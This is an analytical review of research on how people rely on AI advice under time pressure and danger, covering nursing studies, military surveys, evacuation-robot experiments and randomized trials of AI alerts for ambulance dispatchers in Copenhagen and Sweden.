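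*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. In the example, the responder scores 72 alone and 78 with the AI, while the AI scores 80. The responder would have done better by simply following the AI, and so seems to have relied on it too little. Yet the traditional measure gives an over-reliance rate of 70%.

Their solution is to look only at disagreements and compare the responder with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's. The responder and the AI disagreed 32 times, and the responder followed the AI in 18 of those cases, or 56%. If the available evidence was good enough to show who was right each time, the ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI in 20 of the 32 cases, or about 63%, and scored 92. It would have got the other eight cases wrong because both answers were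 wrong. By this definition, the responder slightly under-relied on the AI.

The framework also splits the 14-point gap between 78 and 92 into two losses. An ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI 18 times would still have scored 90. The responder lost the other two points by following the AI too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The remaining 12 points are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. This responder needs to get better at recognising when the AI is wrong, since being told to trust it more or less would hardly help.

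If the evidence had given no clue about who was right, the best policy would have been to follow the AI in every disagreement, and any resulting wrong answers would have been bad luck rather than bad judgement. Similarly, a hospital that evacuates at a 15% chance of flooding makes the right decision, even though the evacuation will usually turn out to be unnecessary. Guo and colleagues also weight mistakes by their consequences instead of counting them equally. This suits emergencies well, but an agency has to know how well good judgement could have done with the available evidence, which is much harder to establish outside a laboratory.

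The traditional rates are still useful because anyone can calculate them and they show how many wrong recommendations the person accepted, though not why. An agency can calculate all of these measures if it records the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer.

Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which may itself change the result. An official who opens a shared map with the forecast already on it never forms an independent opinion, so these experiments could underestimate over-reliance in an operations centre. Twenty of the studies also relied on novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

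### Nurses and a red bar

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, the engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested people closer to the job: 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant monitored ten patients remotely and judged how likely each patient was to need emergency care.

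Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

- no AI help
- a prediction, shown as a percentage chance of an emergency
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The nurses rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. This scale is more sensitive than a yes-or-no answer because it also detects when advice makes a nurse less worried without changing the final decision.

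Accurate predictions improved nurses' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. A fall that large is possible if performance is the gap between nurses' concern for patients in danger and their concern for the rest. Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for an endangered patient and 4 for a stable one, a gap of 3 points. If bad predictions change those ratings to 4 and 5, the nurses are more worried about the stable patient, and the gap becomes −1, a fall of 133%.

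The annotations made little difference. Participants followed a badly wrong prediction even when the explanatory data beside it did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This suggests that showing the evidence next to an AI prediction may not be enough to protect people from its mistakes. A flood map with a bright red zone and a small gauge reading beside it could have the same effect.

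Average performance can hide the danger of occasional, badly wrong predictions. If accurate predictions raised performance by 55% in nine cases out of ten, and a badly wrong one lowered it by 100% in the tenth, the average would still be a gain of about 40%. Morey and his colleagues therefore argue for testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, an approach they call Joint Activity Testing.

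The study is large for this field, and its analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. But it included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would respond. Participants also rated patients in a course exercise, where their ratings had no consequences and they could not go and look at the patient, as a nurse on a ward could.

### The public and the cadets

In the largest study of who follows AI advice, a survey experiment, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some of these advisers as extensively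 tested and others as still in training.

In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers about 23% of the time after seeing a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, but learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

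The pattern is plausible, but switching measures reliance, not over-reliance, because it includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The high end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. And the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, which is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

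Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated right advice from wrong, using only the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
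| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also started with the right answer more often, at least in practice, so they had more chances to be misled. Their trust scores were almost the same as the public's, and trust did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so a questionnaire would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

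The figures for rejecting right advice are less convincing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of the public's 1,592 rounds should have had right advice. The 718 recorded rejections would be about 90% of those rounds, which is hard to believe unless the count includes many people who didn't switch because they already had the right answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether cadets and the public are equally prone to under-reliance.

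Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they switched almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. It is sensible to consider a system's test record, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a label, so the result doesn't show that they could recognise a good system from its performance.

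The difference in following wrong advice is real, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had more technical education than the public sample, and nearly three more years of exposure to AI because the public answered in 2022. The cadets had also volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

A survey task also leaves out much of what makes emergencies difficult. Respondents could not ask a colleague or look for another source, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. In the rounds without a recommendation, they had no chance to revise their first answer, so the experiment could not measure omission errors. Because the advice was right only about half the time on a question with two answers, ignoring it would not have made respondents less accurate on average. An emergency manager whose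 flood model is usually right would be more tempted to rely on it.

### Why a more reliable system can make people less careful

People make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote. Romeo and Conti attribute this to trust, because people stop examining the output of a system they believe is highly reliable.

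The cost-loss rule suggests that this can be rational. Checking a recommendation is a protective action, worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss it would prevent. If a phone call takes five minutes and an undetected mistake wastes 50 minutes of work, the threshold is 10%. A dispatcher should check an AI that is wrong 20% of the time but not one that is wrong 5% of the time. However, people form their habits on ordinary days, when mistakes do little harm. If a mistake could drown someone, a five-minute check is worthwhile even when the AI is almost always right.

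A better AI can therefore leave a team with more undetected errors. These numbers are invented:

| AI accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Share that people catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 90% | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the team does slightly worse because people's checking declines faster than the AI improves. At 99%, people catch none of the AI's errors, but the team still does much better than at 80% or 90%. More automation bias doesn't always mean more mistakes, so an agency shouldn't choose a less accurate model to keep its staff alert.

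However, the remaining errors may be unusually dangerous, because a flood model is most likely to fail in an unprecedented flood, and by then officials may not have had to correct it for years.

A visible failure can also lead people to rely on a system too little. Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first, can greatly reduce trust in automation. A county that has followed its flood model without question for three seasons may ignore it after one mistaken evacuation, even though a single error is very weak evidence of how reliable the model is.

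## Do time pressure and danger make people rely on AI too much?

Checking AI advice takes time, which is scarce in an emergency. People might therefore rely on AI more, accepting advice they can't check. They could also ignore the advice and fall back on habit, because reading and weighing a recommendation takes time too.

People seem more likely to accept AI advice when it is on the screen from the start, the problem is hard to solve unaided and agreeing takes one click. They probably follow habit more often when they already have an answer in mind, as experienced fire commanders often do, and the advice arrives late or needs interpreting. *Between Compliance and Complexity*, for instance, reports that dispatchers in a 2026 study used a decision aid less when events were more complex.

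People can rely on AI more without relying on it too much. When checking its advice requires a five-minute phone call that delays an ambulance, the delay can do harm, so a sensible person will check less.

### Early experiments with automated aids

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

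Suppose, for example, that a hurried operator is right 60% of the time when ignoring the aid, and that time pressure makes the operator follow it in 90% of cases instead of 70%.

| Aid's accuracy | Correct decisions, following it 70% of the time | Correct decisions, following it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| 40% | 46% | 42% |

The operator's behaviour changes in the same way in both rows, so nobody could tell from the behaviour alone whether time pressure had done harm.

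*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) adds that complying with the automation under time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people could see those targets for themselves. In a missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem, so people can use a tool more often without handing over the decision.

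### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative experiment with AI advice. The researchers recruited 316 people online to prescribe medicines for sick aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice with each puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Half the participants worked against two clocks, one for the 20-minute session and one for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

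Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a point in the accuracy score. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was second-best or wrong.

| | Over-reliance, no clocks | Over-reliance, clocks | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
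| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |

The clocks raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice first, a rise that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). When people answered before seeing the advice, over-reliance rose by eight points, which could easily be chance.

Yet time pressure lowered accuracy by only three points among people who saw the AI's advice first, compared with 15 points among people without AI. Participants under time pressure followed more bad advice, but they also needed the good advice more. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations were medicines that would have worked, so some of this over-reliance was accepting an adequate answer to save time.

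Answering before seeing the advice is also slower. At the speeds and scores in the table, a hurried person who sees the advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with about 17 for someone who answers first. If patients are waiting, the delay could do more harm than the errors that answering first prevents.

An earlier experiment by the same team gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who had worked against the clocks kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were no longer a fair comparison. Responders who learn to use a tool in a hurry might also keep rushing on quiet days, though nobody has tested this with responders.

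By contrast, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's advice when they had more time to weigh it. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated quantities, always giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers separately limited the time for that first answer and the time for weighing the advice. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

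The two studies' results are compatible if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they already have. They would keep the AI's answer when the advice comes first, and their own when they answer first because they lack the time to change it. Swaroop and colleagues similarly suggest that people shown advice first use it as a starting point, or *anchor*, and stop adjusting away from it sooner under time pressure. This explanation is still tentative because the time pressure in their experiment applied to both the first answer and the revision, and the small rise in over-reliance among those who answered first does not support it.

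A study of medical experts gives some support to the idea that time pressure increases reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. Their reliance on the AI, measured with a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Because the participants' own estimates were two weeks old, the AI's estimate was in practice the fresh one.

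The countdown did not increase the number of harmful reversals. Rosbach and colleagues counted a reversal when someone's estimate moved across 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. Of 560 estimates made with AI, 29 moved to the correct side and 38 to the wrong side. Half of those 38 happened under the countdown, and they were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points without it. Each average rests on 19 cases, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may simply reflect how inconsistently people judge the same image twice. Overall, the AI made the estimates more accurate.

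Other recent work treats the question as more settled than it is. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on tools and uses this to test a new measure of reliance. Twenty people had one hour to build web applications and another 20 had four hours, and a valid measure was expected to give the hurried group higher scores. Because the test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it can't also be independent evidence that it does. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) is more cautious and warns that the benefits of giving people AI help late in a task may shrink when time is short. An official with ten seconds to decide may not be able to form a useful first answer before seeing the AI's.

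### Following a robot through smoke

Deadlines on a screen put people under time pressure but not in danger. In 2016, the engineer Paul Robinette and his colleagues tried to create both. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how they asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

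The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked door. Robinette also reported that everyone followed the robot however badly it had performed earlier. He was probably leaving out the trials in which it made obvious mistakes during the fire itself, because people questioned its directions only in those trials. Even then, some people obeyed when it sent them toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

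Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since the marked door lay beyond a smoke-filled hallway and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still know where the exits are. The dark, blocked room is much better evidence of over-reliance. The researchers suggested that people saw the robot as an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency, but they did not compare the fire with an otherwise identical calm situation, so the experiment can't show that danger made people obey.

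A later study suggests otherwise. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. To create time pressure, they offered a bonus for a quick exit in one version and told participants in another that they would not survive unless they got out in time. After the robot performed badly, self-reported trust in it fell by 53%, and people who had lost trust generally declined its help in the next round.

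The smoke may explain the difference, but people also faced a different decision. In the maze, they chose on a screen whether to use the robot, which gave them a reason to think about its record. That robot had also failed at the task it would be repeating. In the building, the robot was already pointing, and the volunteers had to reject its directions to do anything else.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a more recent virtual evacuation in which a robot's earlier mistakes affected whether participants followed its guidance, but other people had a larger effect. The table gives the share of participants who followed the guidance.

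| | One robot leads the way | Several robots point along the route |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

In simulations, a crowd running the other way reduced trust in the guiding robot's directions twice as much as an earlier mistake by the robot did, and the two together nearly eliminated that trust. The near-total obedience seen in 2016 therefore does not describe how people treat emergency robots in general. Wagner reports mixed results from physical experiments meant to confirm the simulations.

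Researchers also disagree about the psychology behind these experiments. Wagner argues that danger triggers a fight-or-flight response and makes people react to a robot without considering how well it performs. But the related paper *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites a finding that panic is rare in emergencies and that people tend to follow crowds calmly. Many people also do too little in an emergency. According to Wagner, rescuers found people still at their desks six hours into the evacuation of the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing. For the public, ignoring a correct instruction to leave may be more dangerous than obeying a faulty robot.

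### Random advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) raised the imagined stakes further. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot that had described itself as fallible gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot disagreed half the time, at random.

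| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The often-quoted figure of two-thirds comes from the online experiment. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 65% of the answers that conflicted with the robot's assessment even when it was a box-like machine that communicated only by text.

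The participants plainly trusted the robot too much, but changing their answers was reasonable given what they believed. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, should expect the robot to be right in about 71% of their disagreements. Their mistake was overestimating the robot, and the experiment gave them almost no chance to correct it because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot that was right 85% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds instead of six, a difference few people would notice.

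The experiment also provides little evidence about time pressure. The images flashed past quickly, but participants could take as long as they liked to decide, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful. They also didn't run a version with trivial stakes, so the results can't show whether the threat of killing someone made people more deferential. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), Holbrook suggests that the findings could apply to a paramedic deciding whom to treat first. Unlike a paramedic, who can take a patient's pulse again, the participants had to rely on a fading memory of the images.

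*Raising the Stakes* (2025) varied the stakes and found that people facing higher stakes tended to give up correct answers more often when the AI was wrong, but this was a trend, not a firm result. People who deliberated longer were better at keeping correct answers, but they also rejected more correct advice. This doesn't show that slowing people down causes either effect, since they may have taken longer over advice they already doubted.

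People may defer less on moral questions than on questions of fact. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong, and none who received its advice described following it blindly. But people's written accounts of their reasoning can differ from their behaviour, as with the pilots who got a false fire message.

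### Would trained responders do the same?

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (*Human Factors*, May 2026) proposes a Relative Advantage Theory of how people working with AI make decisions in emergencies. It reports initial evidence consistent with the theory's core assumptions, though other explanations might fit the same evidence. Any such theory has to explain why a deadline increased reliance on AI among Swaroop's participants but reduced it among Cao's.

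None of the experiments on deadlines or danger described here tested emergency responders, and the pathology staff are the closest substitute. Among them, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, which is about as much as the countdown raised it. Only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with military, police and emergency medical personnel.

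Using novices probably biases the results toward reliance. Swaroop's participants had to prescribe for fictional aliens, so they had no habits to fall back on when time was short, as an experienced firefighter would. Tests with novices can therefore show that hurried people rely on advice, but they can hardly detect the opposite tendency to ignore advice and do what one usually does.

Screen tasks may bias the results the other way. Everything needed to solve an alien puzzle was on the screen, so time pressure reduced only thinking time. In an operations centre, a shortage of time also means that nobody phones the crew at the river or waits for the next gauge reading. Losing those independent checks could make over-reliance worse than these experiments show. The timescale also differs. Ten seconds is realistic for some choices during an emergency call, but a county deciding on an evacuation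 has hours, and its officials are short of time because they have many other things to do. Similarly, Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

It is harder to say how the lack of real consequences affects people's reliance on AI. If a family could drown because of a bad forecast, the person using it might check it more carefully, or might be more eager to share the responsibility with a machine.

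How much responders rely on AI may depend more on the order in which they receive information than on how frightened they are. A hurried incident commander who has already chosen an action will probably stick to it, even if the AI correctly advises against it. If a duty officer instead starts with a map showing the AI's flood prediction, they will probably accept that prediction even when it is wrong. These expectations come from experiments on deadlines and have not yet been tested on incident commanders or duty officers.

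## What do dispatchers and emergency officials do with AI advice in practice?

Researchers have run two randomized trials of AI advice for ambulance dispatchers handling real emergencies. In Copenhagen, the advice made no clear difference. In Sweden, dispatchers followed it about four times out of five, and their decisions probably improved a little. Accepting the advice had much greater drawbacks in Copenhagen than in Sweden, which may explain the different results better than the accuracy of the two models does.

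### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognises the cardiac arrest can send the right crew and talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR). In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI alerts helped dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest paramedics.

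The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. Between September 2018 and December 2019, when the probability passed a fixed threshold, a random number generator determined whether a prominent alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

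| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests compared | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in cardiac arrest recognition with and without the alert (p = 0.15), and the evidence for the other differences was no stronger. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software suppressed it.

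Dispatchers who received alerts missed 22 of 318 arrests. They would have missed about 30 at the rate seen in the group without alerts, so the alerts may have helped them recognise about eight more arrests, or may have made no difference. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a loss of about two percentage points in the share of arrests recognised to a gain of about seven.

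The trial was too small to show whether the alerts gave a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even following every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points.

### Why most alerts were false

Across all the calls that the software processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests (its *sensitivity*), compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It correctly identified 97.4% of the other calls as not being arrests (its *specificity*), compared with 99.6% for dispatchers.

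Cardiac arrests made up 1,110 of 169,049 calls, or about 0.66%, so even a specificity of 97.4% produces many false alarms. The table applies the published rates to 100,000 calls.

| In 100,000 calls | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests detected, of 657 | 509 | 558 |
| Arrests missed | 148 | 99 |
| False alarms, in 99,343 other calls | 397 | 2,583 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 56% | 18% |

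The model's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were true, is therefore

558 / (558 + 2,583) = 17.8%.

This figure depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of calls that involve a cardiac arrest. If that share were one in ten, 78% of the model's alerts would be correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity. A vendor that tests a model on a set of calls that includes many cardiac arrests can therefore report a much better figure than dispatchers will see.

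Dispatchers recognised about 90% of the cardiac arrests in the trial's comparison but only 77.5% of all cardiac arrests. This is likely because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were probably easier for both the model and the dispatcher to recognise from the caller's words.

### Was it a mistake to ignore the alerts?

Dispatchers in the two groups failed to recognise 54 arrests that the model had flagged, 22 of them with an alert on the screen. The model also flagged 4,283 calls in which there was no arrest. Nearly two-thirds of those patients received the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that following every alert would have increased emergency dispatches from 56,449 to 57,968, a rise of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised.

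An alert matters most when the dispatcher disagrees with it. In those cases, roughly 54 alerts were true and 1,519 were false, so only about 3.4% were correct, and a dispatcher who ignored an alert was nearly always right about the patient. These figures are approximate because a patient can receive the full response even if the dispatcher hasn't recognised an arrest.

The service as a whole might still have saved lives by obeying the alerts. Under the cost-loss rule, a 3.4% chance justifies sending the extra vehicles if failing to recognise an arrest is at least 29 times as bad as one unnecessary dispatch. That seems likely when ambulances are available, because a patient can die if an arrest is missed. It's less clear on a busy night, when the physician's vehicle may be needed elsewhere. Recognising an arrest also doesn't guarantee treatment, since dispatchers gave CPR instructions in only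 about two-thirds of the calls in the trial.

In the trial, accepting an alert meant sending the full response at once. A smaller first step would have suited such uncertain alerts better. Asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even at a 3.4% chance.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no explanation of its predictions. A dispatcher couldn't tell whether an alert came from a description of gasping or from a misheard word. That may have made alerts easier to dismiss, but the trial didn't include a version with explanations. Blomberg and colleagues regret not training dispatchers more and recommend making the model more specific. Raising its specificity to 98.7% would halve the false alarms, and about 30% of alerts would then be true.

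### What the trial could not detect

The trial's main comparison could not have shown professionals relying on AI too much, although the trial is sometimes used as evidence that they rely on it too little. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588 of them, mostly because the alert had been false, which left only calls in which the model was right.

Some dispatchers may have sent an ambulance because of a false alert, which would be a commission error. To find out, researchers would have to compare how the two groups responded to false alerts, but the published figure of 1,519 lesser responses combines both groups.

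The trial also provides no evidence about omission errors, in which a dispatcher misses an arrest because no alert appears. The researchers did not randomise the calls for the roughly 167 arrests that the model missed. Participants in laboratory experiments often made both kinds of error. In Copenhagen, an overloaded server left a quarter of calls unprocessed, and dispatchers didn't know whether the model was running unless they saw an alert. They therefore had good reason not to be reassured when no alert appeared, but they might be less cautious with a more dependable system.

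The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them. That would make the alerts look less useful than they were.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis of the model's errors. Missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. These can mislead dispatchers too, so the model probably helps least with some of the calls where they most need help.

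### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision in two Swedish regions: which patient should get the only available ambulance when several need one. The trial covered 1,245 such situations between February 2021 and December 2024. Nurses had already judged all the patients to be low priority, which limited the harm a bad recommendation could do.

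The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. The model then scored each patient's risk from the nurse's notes and the answers to standard questions. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, and the dispatcher could reject any recommendation.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst combined score for vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, or to one tied for worst. These signs were usually measured when an ambulance crew reached the patient.

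| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent to the model's top-risk patient | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Correct choice | 68.3% | 62.5% |

For comparison, choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, and always following the model would have been correct 72.2% of the time. The recommendation clearly changed what dispatchers did, but the evidence that it improved their choices is much weaker (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They also estimated some missing vital signs, and they warn that changing the random numbers used in these estimates could determine whether the result was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

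The dispatchers seem to have wanted the advice. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons in which the dispatcher repeated the request before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the recommendation was initially hidden, and some dispatchers may have tried again in the hope of seeing it.

Dispatchers also sent ambulances faster with the recommendation. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 without it. The recommendation may have helped settle discussions sooner, or dispatchers may have consulted the nurses less. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is not firm evidence of a benefit, but it is a reason to study speed further.

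The screen also showed how confident the model was, using red for high confidence and orange for low. Dispatchers took almost no notice:

| Model's confidence | Dispatchers followed the recommendation | Model's choice was correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Low | 80.3% | 67.4% |

If trust had been calibrated, the difference in the first column would have been larger. The choice of colours may explain the smaller difference, since people easily read red and orange as levels of urgency.

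Overruling the model did the most harm when its confidence was high. If dispatchers had followed every high-confidence recommendation and kept their own decisions in low-confidence cases, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost as many as if they had always followed the model. So in low-confidence cases, the dispatchers' decisions were about as accurate as the model's.

These figures may be unfair to the dispatchers, because vital signs don't capture everything that makes a case urgent. Someone with a broken hip can be in severe pain with a nearly normal pulse, and a dispatcher who sent the ambulance to that patient first would often be marked wrong.

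Spangler and colleagues found no evidence that dispatchers followed the model less as the trial went on, but the data don't rule it out. The estimated odds of following it fell by 2% a month (p = 0.07). At that rate, the odds would fall by about 60% over the trial's 46 months. An agency that introduces such a tool should keep measuring how staff use it after the first year.

### Why the two trials differ

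In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant sending extra vehicles, and more than four alerts in five were false. In Sweden, an ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so following the recommendation required no extra resources. The Swedish dispatchers had also requested the comparison, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared mid-conversation, when the dispatcher may already have formed an opinion. This is consistent with the earlier experiments on time pressure, in which hurried people seemed to keep whichever answer they already had.

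The trials also differed in country, model and type of patient, so they can't establish which difference mattered. But they show that a more accurate model doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. A county, for example, can't tell from the accuracy of DeepMind's hurricane tracks how its officials will use them.

*Between Compliance and Complexity* reports that dispatchers used an automatic ambulance-assignment system less as events grew more complex. In difficult cases they chose the ambulance themselves, although agencies often buy decision support to help staff with complicated situations.

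Dispatchers who use assignment software less in complex events are under-relying on it only if its choices would have been better than theirs. A dispatcher who has just heard from a caller that a crash has blocked a bridge and injured several people may know more than the software does. An agency therefore needs to compare the outcomes of automatic and manual choices in events of similar difficulty. If it looks only at total use, it may conclude that staff have accepted the software even though they stop using it in the hardest cases.

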